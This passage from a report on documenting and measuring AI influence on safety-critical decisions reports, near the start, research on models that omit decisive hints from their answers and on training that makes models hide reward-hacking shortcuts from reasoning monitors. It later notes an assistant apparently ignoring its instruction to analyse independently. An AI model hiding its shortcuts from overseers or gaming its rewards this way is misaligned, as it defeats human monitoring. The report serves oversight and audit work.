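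The final answer is a poorer guide than the reasoning to what influenced the model. With a rougher keyword search, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines the same gap and treats the private reasoning as a separate channel for observing a model. A company loses that channel if it stores only the answer.

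These percentages depend on how the runs were judged. A different method put the overall rate for the same 10,276 runs at 82.6%. The questions came from academic tests and the hints were deliberately misleading, so the 69.7% figure can't be applied to an engineering assistant. The experiment does show that a fluent explanation can omit what changed the answer, and that the risk varies greatly between models.

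Some research supports taking a model's explanations seriously. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with similar inputs, and concludes that models' explanations of their own answers do help. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well, but also that a model may settle on an answer early and keep producing reasoning long afterwards.

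The two sets of findings are compatible, because an explanation can improve someone's predictions on average and still leave out the decisive influence in the single case that an accident reviewer has to examine.

### How training can hide shortcuts

Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), a page of posts on the forum LessWrong, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the written reasoning. The model sometimes took shortcuts, which are ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended. It left 11.2% of them unmentioned at the start of the run and 36.4% by the end.

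Over the same run, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the drop.

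A penalty on the output alone can have a similar effect. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes an experiment in which researchers penalised a model for using the phrase "ground truth" in its output. The phrase almost disappeared from the reasoning as well, but the model kept solving the task by reading the answer from a variable with that name.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes Google's statement that it avoids training directly against the monitors that check its models' reasoning. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic accidentally trained against the written reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview in about 8% of training episodes, and this was at least its second such incident.

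A deployer can ask its provider whether training ever rewarded or penalised the model's reasoning. A provider that adapted someone else's model may not know, and the deployer cannot easily tell from the reasoning text.

### How to label an explanation

An AI explanation should go in the output field, not under the person's reasons. It should be labelled as system-generated text, with the model version, and marked "unchecked" by default.

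The label should also show whether the system wrote the explanation before the answer, with it, or in reply to a later question. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give different answers and explanations for identical inputs. An explanation requested the next day, or during an investigation, comes from a new run and is weak evidence about the original run. Asking for an explanation can also make a model's answers less accurate, so a company should test the tool the way its staff will use it.

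People can check some explanations. Suppose the pressure tool in the invented case has a language-model assistant, and the assistant attributes the estimate of 1.50 mainly to low gas readings. An engineer can rerun the tool with higher gas readings and nothing else changed. The explanation is probably wrong if the estimate stays at 1.50, but has passed one test if the estimate rises. If the tool's results vary from run to run, the engineer would need to repeat the test several times. The label could then read: "Generated by the assistant after the estimate. Checked: higher gas readings raised the estimate to 1.53."

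Passing this test would show only that the tool responds to gas readings. The estimate could still be too low for this well. But the explanation also includes the claim that the well's gas readings are low, which the supervisor can confirm on an instrument. "I checked the gas readings myself and they were low" belongs under the person's reasons because it describes something the supervisor did and someone else can verify it.

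### Late entries and AI-drafted text

Someone who writes the record after learning the outcome may misremember what they thought beforehand. The supervisor in the invented case may honestly remember being confident about 1.56 if the section goes smoothly, or having had doubts if fluid enters the well.

The record should show both when the supervisor decided and when they wrote the entry. A late entry is still useful, and after an alarm it is the only kind possible. But if nobody wrote down the supervisor's own judgement before the supervisor saw the AI system's advice, the field for that judgement should read "not recorded". A figure filled in later from memory would look like one written down beforehand.

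AI assistants create a newer problem because they can draft a complete record in seconds without explaining the decision. A typical draft might read: "After considering the tool's recommendation, the geology and the available alternatives, the supervisor selected an appropriate density." This would be equally true if the supervisor had chosen 1.55, 1.56 or 1.60. Reviewers can test a record by imagining a different decision. If the stated reason would still fit, the record does not explain the choice.

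An AI assistant can safely copy times, versions and readings from the log, since anyone can check the copy against the original. It has no access to the supervisor's thinking, so any reasons it drafts are guesses, and a tired supervisor may sign them because they sound sensible. The assistant is better used to point out empty fields or ask what would change the decision. The supervisor should answer in their own words, because their actual reasons, even badly written, are more useful to an investigator than polished guesses.

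### Missing versions and unconnected logs

A model's name does not identify its version. Young found that the model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time, whereas Chen and colleagues had reported 39% in 2025. Young gives three likely reasons for the difference: the new hints were more explicit, the judging was different, and the company serving the model may have updated it between the studies. Young saved the model's identifier, the provider and the time of every run, but still could not tell whether the model had changed.

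An operator that uses an AI system over the internet could be in the same position after an accident. It should ask the provider for a fixed version and notice of any change. If the provider offers neither, the operator can run the same test cases every week and keep the results. A sudden difference would at least show roughly when something changed. The version field should also cover settings and reference data. In the invented case, correcting the file on the nearby well could change the pressure tool's estimate even if the model stayed the same.

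The last failure is easy to miss because both documents may be good on their own. Suppose the supervisor ran the pressure tool three times that morning with slightly different inputs and wrote only "tool recommended 1.55". The log contains all three runs, but nobody can tell which one the supervisor relied on. The rig's log may also use universal time while the supervisor writes down local time, so searching the log for the time the supervisor wrote down finds the wrong run.

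The supervisor can record most of what the AI system contributed by copying the run number from the screen. The record should also mention any other runs, because someone who repeats a question until they get an answer they like has made a different decision from someone who asks once. Where the software allows it, the supervisor should enter the decision record's number in the software's log. If the company later discovers that version 4.2 gave faulty estimates, it can use the log to find every decision that relied on them.

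A company can test the links between decision records and AI runs before it needs them. Someone picks a few decision records at random and asks a colleague who was not involved to find the exact run behind each one. They then pick a few runs and ask the colleague which decisions those runs informed. If the colleague has to ask the supervisor, the link is missing.

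## Measuring how far the AI changed the decision

Once a decision record contains a person's own judgement, the AI system's advice and the final decision, a company can calculate how far the advice moved the decision. With records of several hundred similar decisions, it can also calculate how well the system's output predicts what people do. Researchers have proposed ways to find out which step mattered when an AI system works through several steps before giving its advice.

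People can easily read too much into these numbers. None of them shows whether a decision was right, or who should answer for it.

### Weight of advice

Psychologists study advice by asking people for an estimate, showing them someone else's and letting them revise their own. They then calculate the weight of advice, which is how far a person moved towards the advice as a share of the whole distance:

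weight of advice = (final judgement − initial judgement) / (advice − initial judgement)

In the invented drilling case, the supervisor lowered the planned fluid density from 1.60 to 1.56 after the tool recommended 1.55. The weight of advice is (1.56 − 1.60) / (1.55 − 1.60) = 0.8. It would be 0 if the supervisor had kept 1.60 and 1 if they had adopted 1.55.

Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way from their own estimate towards the adviser's when the description of the adviser suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* gives two possible explanations for why people don't move further. They may stay too close to their own first estimate, and they know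 their own reasons but not the adviser's.

A weight of 0.8 is high by comparison, but it doesn't show that the supervisor trusted the tool too much. If the tool had much better information, the supervisor may have been too cautious in moving only 80% of the way.

Calculating the weight of advice requires an initial judgement written down before the advice appeared. The advice and the final choice are not enough, because a supervisor who had intended 1.56 all along would score 0 with the same two figures. Recalling the initial judgement later can also distort the result, since a recalled figure of 1.58 would give 0.67.

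The formula also counts the whole change as an effect of the advice. If a geologist had phoned the supervisor between 09:20 and 10:30 to warn of weak rock, part of the move from 1.60 would be due to that warning. A reviewer has to check the supervisor's stated reasons for such influences.

### When the formula breaks down

The formula divides by zero when the advice equals the initial judgement. *Belief Revision and Delusions* explains that a better formula would not help, because nobody can tell whether the person kept their own answer or adopted the adviser's. The advice matched the initial judgement for 2.33% of the answers in that experiment and 0.67% in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* Matches are probably more common on a rig, where an experienced supervisor and a good tool should often produce the same figure.

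Decisions that don't involve numbers have the same problem. A driller may decide to stop before seeing the tool recommend the same. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance on the tool from such a case, since the driller may have ignored it. A company that reports "staff followed the AI's advice 95% of the time" is therefore reporting how often staff agreed with the AI, which may have little to do with how much the AI influenced them.

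For choices like this, researchers often use the switch fraction, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how often people change their initial answer to adopt the AI's. Some of those changes will be mistakes. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians occasionally gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong suggestion. Researchers can count such cases because they know the right diagnosis, but a company that stopped drilling may never learn whether it needed to.

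Small gaps between the judgement and the advice also distort the measure. Suppose the tool in the invented case had recommended 1.59 and the supervisor had still chosen 1.56 for other reasons. The weight of advice would be 4, which is meaningless as a share. Researchers usually cap such values at 0 or 1, as *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* did for 2.67% of its observations. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) also leaves out cases where the gap was under five units before averaging.

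*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* also describes fitting a single weight to all the decisions at once, which counts each decision in proportion to the square of its gap. This can give a very different result from a simple average. If one decision has a gap of 0.05 and a weight of 0.8, and another has a gap of 0.01 and a weight of 0, the simple average is 0.4, but the fitted weight is 0.77 because the first decision counts 25 times as much. A company should therefore state which method it used. It should also keep the uncapped values, because a value of 4 suggests that something other than the advice drove the decision.

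The formula printed in *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death* takes the absolute value of the gap in the denominator. In the invented case, where the advice is below the initial judgement, that version gives −0.8 instead of 0.8.

### Whether people should judge before seeing the advice

Asking for an initial judgement might itself change the decision. Experiments suggest that professionals who commit to a judgement before seeing the AI's advice follow it slightly less, with no clear effect on overall accuracy.

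Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 kinds of finding in X-rays of 40 dogs. Eleven of them saw the AI's results together with the X-rays. The other eight recorded a provisional answer, then saw the AI's results and could revise it.

Final answers matched the AI's on 91% of findings in the group that saw its results from the start, and on 89% in the group that answered first. Both figures overstate the AI's influence, because it flagged only 11% of the possible findings. A radiologist who marked every finding absent would also have matched it on 89%. The groups differed more on the findings the AI flagged. Radiologists who saw its results from the start reported 71% of these, and those who answered first reported 65%.

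For findings that needed immediate care, the gap almost disappeared (67% against 65%). Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have put more effort into these findings. This is mildly reassuring for high-hazard work, but the researchers chose this comparison only after seeing the main results.

Overall accuracy was 91% for those who saw the AI's results from the start and 90% for those who answered first, a difference that could be due to chance. On findings where experts rarely disagree, seeing the AI's results from the start seemed to improve accuracy when the AI was right and reduce it when the AI was wrong. Answering first took no longer.

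Answering before seeing the AI's answer seemed to make people stubborn. Radiologists who did so changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, and those 70 were about 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI's. The AI was right more often than they were, so they probably rejected a lot of good advice.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial in which 70 physicians worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average. Those who answered first scored 75% before consulting the AI and 82% afterwards. The difference between 85% and 82% could be chance, but physicians who saw the AI first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. Answering first took about a minute longer per case, which could also be chance.

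However, the trial changed the AI's input as well as the order, because physicians who answered first also pasted their answers into the AI system. The system was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but apparently it didn't. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had been given them and 3% when it had not. The physicians who answered first may therefore have received less independent advice, which could explain their lower scores just as well as the order does.

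Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using 61 published medical cases and 21 configurations of eight language models. When the models first saw expert reasoning that included the correct diagnosis, they listed that diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often, partly because they repeated it from the expert's reasoning. When the reasoning left out the correct diagnosis, they listed it 5.4 points less often on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model, and negligible for some newer models given more time to reason.

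The weight of advice is therefore misleading if the AI system was given the person's judgement. Suppose a language-model assistant in the invented case recommended 1.58 only because the supervisor's 1.60 was in the prompt. If the supervisor accepted 1.58, the weight would be 1, suggesting complete reliance on the AI.

The experiments used X-rays and written cases, which differ from decisions on a drill floor, and neither gives much reason to expect that a company will make better decisions by asking people to judge first. The better reason to ask is that nobody can measure the AI's influence afterwards without the initial judgement, and writing it down takes little time.

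### Douer and Meyer's responsibility measure

Weight of advice describes one decision. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a measure for a series of decisions. It is the share of the variation in people's actions that the automation's output does not explain. They call this share the human's responsibility, by which they mean causal contribution, not blame.

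The measure uses entropy, a standard way to express uncertainty in bits. A choice between two equally common actions has an entropy of 1 bit, and an action that people always take has an entropy of 0. For a system that only advises, the formula is:

responsibility = H(X | Y) / H(X)

X is the human's action and Y is the system's output. H(X) is an observer's uncertainty about the action before seeing the output, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing it. The score ranges from 0, when the output completely determines the action, to 1, when seeing the output does not reduce the observer's uncertainty at all.

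Suppose a tool advises supervisors on 200 occasions, recommending "continue" on 100 and "stop" on 100, and they follow each type of recommendation 95 times out of 100. The two actions are equally common, so H(X) is 1 bit. The remaining uncertainty is −(0.95 log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 log₂ 0.05), or about 0.29 bits, and the responsibility score is 0.29.

The agreement rate alone does not determine the score. Suppose that in 1,000 decisions the tool recommends stopping 10 times, and supervisors stop on those occasions and on 10 others. They agree with the tool 99% of the time, but the score is 0.57. The lower score is reasonable because the tool did not recommend half of the stops. This makes the score more useful than the agreement rate for a company whose most important action is also its rarest.

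Two of Douer and Meyer's later papers contain a misprint that matters to anyone programming the formula. They give H(X | Y) as the joint entropy of X and Y minus H(X), but the subtracted term should be H(Y). The error makes no difference in the example with 200 decisions, but in the one with 1,000 it would give 0.14 instead of 0.57.

### Why a higher score is not better

If supervisors always follow a tool, the score is 0. In the example with 200 decisions, the score rises to 0.29 if they press the wrong button 5% of the time, because the formula counts a random override the same as a well-reasoned one.

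Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, found something similar in a laboratory. Sixty students played quality inspectors and judged whether an item was defective from the height of a rectangle, aided by a red or green signal from an automated system. Douer and Meyer varied how well the students could tell the heights apart and how accurate the system was. They compared each group's score with that of someone who combined the height and the signal perfectly.

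| Student's own accuracy | System's accuracy | Score with perfect use | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Low | High | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| High | Low | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| High | High | 0.47 | 0.60 |

The less accurate students contributed far more than they should have when the system was accurate. They would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the signal every time, which would have given them a score of 0. A company that required a minimum score from its supervisors as proof of human control could therefore make its decisions worse.

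A low score is also ambiguous, because the measure counts only what the human adds beyond the system's output. It can't distinguish a supervisor who depends on the tool from one who independently agrees with it. If the supervisor and the tool both read the same reliable gauge, they will nearly always agree, and the score will be close to 0 even if the supervisor never looks at the tool.

To calculate the score, a company needs the system's output and the human's action for many comparable decisions made under stable conditions. A model update, a new crew or growing fatigue can change the relationship between output and action. Douer and Meyer suggest limiting the calculation to stable periods, such as the time after people have learned to use the system. On a rig where the provider updates the software every few months, such periods may contain too few decisions for a reliable result.

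### The dairy control room

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the measure to a cheese factory in Israel. Sensors on 30 milk tanks raise an alert when a tank is empty, and the control room operator then presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a faulty sensor reports that a tank is empty when it still contains milk, which flushing would ruin. The operator can instead walk to the tank and look inside, but this delays production by about 15 minutes.

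Each tank produces 4.8 correct alerts a day and very few false ones, so an alert is right 99.975% of the time. Operators estimated that their own judgment of whether a tank was empty was right about 90% of the time. Even when an operator suspects a false alert, the chance that the tank is empty is 99.775%.

Flushing a tank that contains milk costs 5,040 shekels on average, and a needless check costs 750. For an operator who suspects a false alert, the expected cost is about 11 shekels for flushing and about 748 for checking. An operator who wants to minimise costs should therefore follow every alert. The alert completely determines the action, so the calculated human responsibility is zero.

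That zero applies to an ideal operator, since Douer and colleagues calculated what operators should do and didn't measure what they did. It also depends on the stakes. With the same sensors, a suspicious operator should check the tank if flushing the milk would cost more than about 333,000 shekels. In high-hazard work, where acting on a false signal might kill someone, a system that is right 99.975% of the time can still leave the operator with a real decision.

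Douer and colleagues then described three incidents to five members of staff: an operator, a shift supervisor, a production worker, the quality manager and the chief financial officer. In the first incident, an operator followed a false alert and the factory lost 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. The operator they interviewed thought following the alert was mostly correct and rated the responsibility of the operator in the story as low. The shift supervisor held the operator in the story fully responsible, and the other three gave similar ratings.

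In the second incident, the loss was 2,000 shekels, and the operator had reason to think the tank might be empty. The shift supervisor and the two managers now held the operator only partly responsible, while the production worker still held the operator fully responsible. In the third, the operator doubted an alert, checked the tank and found the alert was right. Most of the five approved of the check, but three still held the operator responsible for the delay.

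Douer and colleagues call these ratings anecdotal because they come from one person in each role. They compare the pattern to the fundamental attribution error, a tendency to explain other people's actions by their character and overlook their circumstances.

But the staff may have had a point about the first incident, because they were judging a particular alert and the calculated zero is for the average alert. The shift manager had filled the tank half an hour earlier, and a full tank lasts about four hours. Anyone who knew that had much stronger evidence of a false alert than the 90% judgement in the calculation. The shift supervisor complained that the operator could have called to ask.

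### Measures for a single past event

Entropy can't be calculated from one event, because one event doesn't show how often the alternatives occur. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) therefore proposed two other measures for investigating a single decision that a human made with a system's help.

One estimates the human's share in forming the information behind the decision. The investigator works out how likely each possible state of affairs was in three ways: from the system's output alone, from the human's own observations alone, and from both combined. The share is:

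D(combined, system) / (D(combined, system) + D(combined, human))

D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical sets of probabilities to 1 for sets with nothing in common. The share is close to 1 if the combined view nearly matches the human's, and close to 0 if it nearly matches the system's.

The other measure asks how reasonable the action was. The investigator gives each outcome a value, calculates the expected value of each action from the combined probabilities, and compares the chosen action with the best one:

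reasonableness = e^(value of chosen action) / e^(value of best action)

The best action always scores 1.

In Douer and Meyer's example, a system raises an alarm about a fault that is present 20% of the time. The alarm alone implies a 72% chance of a fault, while the human's reading alone implies 1%. Together they imply 8%. The distance from the combined view to the system's is 0.58 and to the human's is 0.16, so the human's share is 0.58 / (0.58 + 0.16), or about 79%.

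The human ignores the alarm, and the fault turns out to be real. With the values in the example, ignoring the alarm had an expected value of 7.6, while acting on it had an expected value of −8.4. The decision therefore scores 1 for reasonableness, which means it was entirely reasonable, even though 8% of such decisions would go wrong, as this one did.

This separation of the decision from its outcome is the most useful feature of the method, but it requires a lot of data. The investigator must know how common the fault is, how often the system misses it or raises a false alarm, what the human observed and how strong that evidence was. In the invented case, the relevant probability would be that the formation pressure exceeds 1.53. The tool's 90% range of 1.48 to 1.52 implies a probability of about 0.7% if its errors follow a normal distribution. The supervisor recorded a density of 1.60 but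 no probability, so nobody can calculate the supervisor's share. A company that wants to use this measure has to ask people for a probability before showing them the tool's advice.

The share is also calculated for someone who combines the evidence perfectly, so it would be 79% whether a person studied their own instrument or barely glanced at it.

Another weakness of the reasonableness score is that it depends on the unit in which the investigator expresses value. If the chosen action is worth 0.25 less than the best one, it scores 0.78. If the investigator switches to a unit a tenth as large, the difference becomes 2.5 and the score drops to 0.08, although the decision is the same. Investigators would do better to report the expected values instead of the score.

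### Tracing an AI agent's output to one of its steps

All these measures treat the AI's advice as a single item. But an AI agent might search the company's files, run a pressure calculation and then write a recommendation. If the recommendation is wrong, the company will want to know which step caused the error.

Mahale, who showed how little the EU's logging rules require, also examines methods for measuring how far an AI changed a decision. The basic idea is to rerun the agent repeatedly from one step, letting it choose again at that step. The difference between the average result and the actual one is the step's effect. It is harder to decide how to treat the later steps, which may involve some randomness of their own.

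Mahale tested two methods on a constructed chain of four steps, each of which produces a 0 or 1. The first and third steps have no influence on the outcome. The second step, a retrieval, largely determines it. The fourth step, an action, copies the retrieval's value nine times in ten and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of the second and fourth values. In the example run both are 1, so the outcome is 1.

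| Step | Effect if later steps choose afresh | Effect if later steps reuse their original random draws |
|---|---|---|
| First, irrelevant | −0.50 | 0 |
| Second, decisive retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Third, irrelevant | −0.05 | 0 |
| Fourth, carries out the action | −0.05 | −0.05 |

If later steps choose again when the first step is rerun, the irrelevant first step gets the same score as the decisive retrieval step, because the new retrieval changes the outcome. Mahale proves that the two scores are identical in every run of this chain, so collecting more data would not tell the two steps apart.

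Reusing the original random draws solves this problem, because the retrieval then makes the same choice as before unless the step under test affects it. But a score of zero under this method does not prove that a step was irrelevant. In about one run in ten, the fourth step reverses the retrieval's value. The outcome is then the average of 0 and 1 whatever the retrieval picks, so the decisive step scores exactly zero.

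The one-in-ten rate comes from how Mahale built the chain, and the cancellation is exact only because the second and fourth steps count equally. Nobody knows how often something similar happens in real agents.

The investigator can reveal the hidden influence with a third calculation, which reruns the retrieval but keeps the fourth step as it originally happened. The retrieval then has an effect of magnitude 0.25, even in the runs where it had scored zero. However, this calculation forces the agent into a combination it would rarely produce. In this chain, the combination would occur only one time in ten when the retrieval's value changes.

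A step can also score zero because rerunning it always produces the same choice. Mahale recommends reporting both each step's effect and how often its choice changed.

Even sound methods can identify different steps. A rule proposed by the researcher Jaineet Shah is designed to find the point when the outcome was settled, and it selected the fourth step in all 60 test runs. Mahale's method is designed to find the step whose own choice made the most difference, and it selected the retrieval in 52 of those runs. Both results are defensible, so an investigator has to state which question the method was meant to answer.

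### What an agent's log must contain

An ordinary log may let someone list an agent's steps in order. For that, Mahale requires an identifier for the run, the type, input and output of each step, a note of which earlier step supplied its input, and the rule that turned the steps into a decision. To test what caused the output, an investigator must also be able to replay a step with everything else unchanged. That takes more data:

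- the key that generated each random choice
- the probabilities from which the model chose
- the versions of the model, software and hardware
- any outside data that a tool read, with the time
- a label showing which tools are safe to run again

Including the random keys takes no extra resources if developers plan for them, but nobody can add them afterwards. Without them, a replay has to resample the later steps, which can again make irrelevant steps look decisive. Storing the probabilities takes the most resources.

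Setting a language model to its least random mode does not guarantee the same answer each time. Mahale cites an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which 1,000 runs of one prompt in that mode produced 80 different answers. The answers varied because the server grouped requests differently as its load changed.

The label on each tool matters especially in high-hazard operations. An agent can safely repeat a file search for an investigation, but it must not resend a setting to a pump. The investigator would have to replay that step in a simulator or leave it out, and record which they did.

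Mahale did not test any deployed system because no suitable one was available, but the paper includes a detailed plan for comparing ordinary logs with the measured causes of an agent's decisions. No provider has tried to meet the logging requirements. For now, a company buying an agent can use the requirements as a list of things to ask for, but it should not expect a supplier to show reliably which step caused a bad recommendation.

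### Which question each measure answers

The table includes the switch fraction because many operational decisions, such as whether to stop, have no numerical scale.

| Question | Measure | Data needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far did this person move towards the advice? | Weight of advice | Initial judgement, advice and final decision | Gives no result if the advice matched the initial judgement |
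| How often do people switch to the AI's answer? | Switch fraction | Initial choice, advice and final choice for many decisions | Does not show whether switching was right |
| How much of people's behaviour does the system's output leave unexplained? | Responsibility score | Outputs and actions for many comparable decisions in stable conditions | Random overrides raise it |
| How much of the information behind one past decision came from the human? | Human share in forming the information | How common the hazard is, the system's error rates and the strength of the human's own evidence | Assumes that the human combined the evidence perfectly |
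| Was one past action sensible, given what the person could know? | Reasonableness score | The same data, plus a value for each outcome | Changes with the unit of value |
| Which step of an AI agent caused its output? | Causal attribution | A log that allows someone to replay each step | A zero does not prove that a step was irrelevant, and nobody has tested Mahale's methods on a deployed system |

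## Following up the assumptions

A decision that is right when people make it can be wrong a day later. In the invented drilling case, a fluid density of 1.56 is safe only while the supervisor's four written assumptions stay true, and the crew will learn more about each assumption as the well gets deeper. The company needs people to check the assumptions and must decide beforehand what they will do if one fails.

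### How assumption-based planning works

Load-bearing assumptions and signposts come from assumption-based planning, a method that RAND, an American research organisation, developed for the US Army. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes how the method grew out of an Army exercise that looked up to 30 years ahead. The Army's planners had been extending current trends, which works badly when the future is very uncertain.

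With the new method, planners start from an existing plan. They define signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions for each assumption in the plan that is both load-bearing and vulnerable.

It can be hard to find a signpost that is both unambiguous and genuine. In one future the Army considered, the United Nations had replaced the United States as the world's policeman. Dewar and colleagues point out that even UN intervention in each of the next seven conflicts would not clearly show that this had happened. Planners would have to judge how many interventions were enough and weigh them against any contrary cases.

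A drilling crew has an easier task, because a measured pressure is either above 1.53 or not. But a drifting gauge can still give the crew a false signal, which can be as misleading as the deliberate deception by military opponents that Dewar and colleagues had in mind.

Some useful signposts appear long before an assumption is likely to fail. Dewar and colleagues retell how Shell considered building a multibillion-dollar platform for gas from Troll, the field where the Deepsea Bollsta incident later happened. The case for the platform depended partly on gas prices staying the same. European countries had informally agreed to limit Soviet supplies to 35% of their oil and gas markets, and Shell's planners feared that a political thaw could end the limit and lower prices. They looked for people who might lead such a thaw, and their list included Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan.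 In 1985 Gorbachev made Aganbegyan chief economic adviser, years before the limit looked likely to end.

Shaping actions help to keep an assumption true, and hedging actions prepare for its failure. In the 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar explains the difference with a dinner date that depends on an unreliable car. Before the date, having the car repaired is a shaping action, and asking a neighbour for permission to borrow theirs is a hedging action.

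Using the neighbour's car on the night would be a contingency action. Eisinger and colleagues distinguish this from hedging because people take a contingency action only once events have departed from the plan. A contingency action often works only if somebody hedged earlier. If nobody asked the neighbour in advance, for example, the neighbour may be out in the car.

In the invented case, nobody can shape the pressure in the rock. The supervisor can shape other assumptions by having the downhole sensor calibrated before the section starts and by blocking software updates until the section ends. Loading enough weighting material to make the fluid heavier is a hedge. Pumping heavier fluid into the well after a high pressure reading is a contingency action, which the crew can take only if the material is on board.

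### Whether to wait for a warning

Hedges cost money, so a company will want to put some of them off until a signpost appears. Dewar and colleagues give a test for when this is safe. The company can wait if a warning will come early enough for the hedge to take effect, or if it could still act fast enough after the assumption had failed without warning. Otherwise it should consider acting now.

The drilling crew needs up to four hours to raise the fluid in the well to 1.60. Suppose a test shows a formation pressure of 1.52, and the pressure rises by 0.01 with every 100 metres of depth. At 20 metres an hour, the crew has five hours before the pressure reaches 1.53, and can start mixing when the test result arrives. At 40 metres an hour, it has only two and a half hours, so it would need to have heavier fluid ready in the tanks before the test, or slow down or stop drilling while it mixed some.

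This calculation assumes that the pressure rises gradually. If the pressure could jump where one layer of rock meets another, a test above the boundary would give no warning, and four hours would be far too long to wait afterwards. In that case, the crew should have the heavier fluid ready from the start. The supervisor recorded that the crew could respond within four hours, but whether that is fast enough depends on how quickly the pressure can change.

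### Berner and Flage's extension to risk management

A risk assessment usually ends with a report, and somebody else then has to deal with the assumptions in it. Berner and Flage (2017), in *Creating risk management strategies based on uncertain assumptions*, extended their earlier scheme, which guided the analyst who carries out the assessment. The extended scheme also guides the risk manager on how to follow up the assumptions after the decision, with strategies based on assumption-based planning.

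Berner and Flage's example of a decision whose assumptions need following up is the choice between techniques for plugging and abandoning an old oil well. The consequences last a long time and future events are very uncertain, so analysts have to rely on uncertain assumptions. Berner and Flage point out that this makes it difficult to ensure that the risk will remain acceptable.

Suppose a company chooses a particular plug on the assumption that the pressure beneath it will not rise much. The engineers who chose the plug may have retired by the time the assumption fails, so the company should assign responsibility for the assumption to a permanent post. A survey that found gas bubbling from the seabed would be a poor signpost, because the plug would already be leaking. Rising pressure in neighbouring wells that reach the same reservoir could show much earlier that the assumption was weakening.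 Testing the plug before the rig leaves would be a shaping action, and keeping the drawings that a later crew would need to repair it would be a hedge.

Berner and Flage illustrate their scheme with an example, which does not show that companies using it catch failing assumptions sooner. The scheme also requires someone to assess how sensitive the risk is to each assumption. A company that buys an AI tool may be unable to do this if the provider does not let it rerun the model with different inputs. The company can still work out how wrong the output could be before the decision would have to change, as the supervisor did with the 0.03.

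### Who checks what

The nuclear industry has a routine for following up assumptions over long periods. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, set it out in a 2019 guide to managing risk when decommissioning nuclear facilities. Operators may write the first plan for dismantling a reactor decades before the work begins, and may have to assume, for example, that a disposal site for the waste will be open by then.

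The IAEA recommends a register with a row for each key assumption. Each row lists the assumption's origin, its uncertainty, any work under way to reduce that uncertainty, and how often to review the assumption. The operator is responsible for arranging the reviews. A major modification to the facility can trigger an extra review.

A review may confirm the assumption as fact, find that it has become more or less uncertain, or find that it no longer holds. In the last case, the operator replaces the assumption but keeps the old one on the register so people can trace the change. If nobody can reduce the uncertainty enough, the IAEA suggests considering changing the plan so that it no longer relies on the assumption. In the invented case, that would mean going back to 1.60, provided the rock could withstand it.

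The IAEA template has no columns for a threshold or for who may stop the work. Decommissioning planners can often do without them because they have months to discuss a failed assumption, but a drilling crew needs both. The table adds both columns for the invented case, with invented owners and limits.

| Assumption | Owner | Check | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The formation pressure is at most 1.53 | Pressure engineer | Downhole tester, in the first suitable rock and then every 100 metres where the rock allows | Warning at 1.52; failure above 1.53 | At 1.52, prepare heavier fluid and test again sooner. Above 1.53, stop drilling, leave the pipe in place and raise the density |
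| The downhole sensor is accurate | Fluid engineer | Compare it with the weighed fluid at each stop to add pipe | A difference of more than 0.01 | Stop relying on the tool's estimate until someone finds the cause |
| The section ends above 3,200 metres | Driller | Depth on the driller's screen | 3,100 metres, the planned end | Stop; going deeper needs a new decision |
| The crew can reach 1.60 within four hours | Fluid engineer | Count the weighting material at the start of each shift | Less than the amount needed for 1.60 | Stop drilling until the crew has more |

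The warning at 1.52 gives the crew time to prepare while the decision still stands. Above 1.53, the crew leaves the pipe in place because pulling it would lower the pressure in the well when the margin is smallest. Section 16 of the Management Regulations requires criteria for updating an analysis, and these thresholds can also serve as those criteria.

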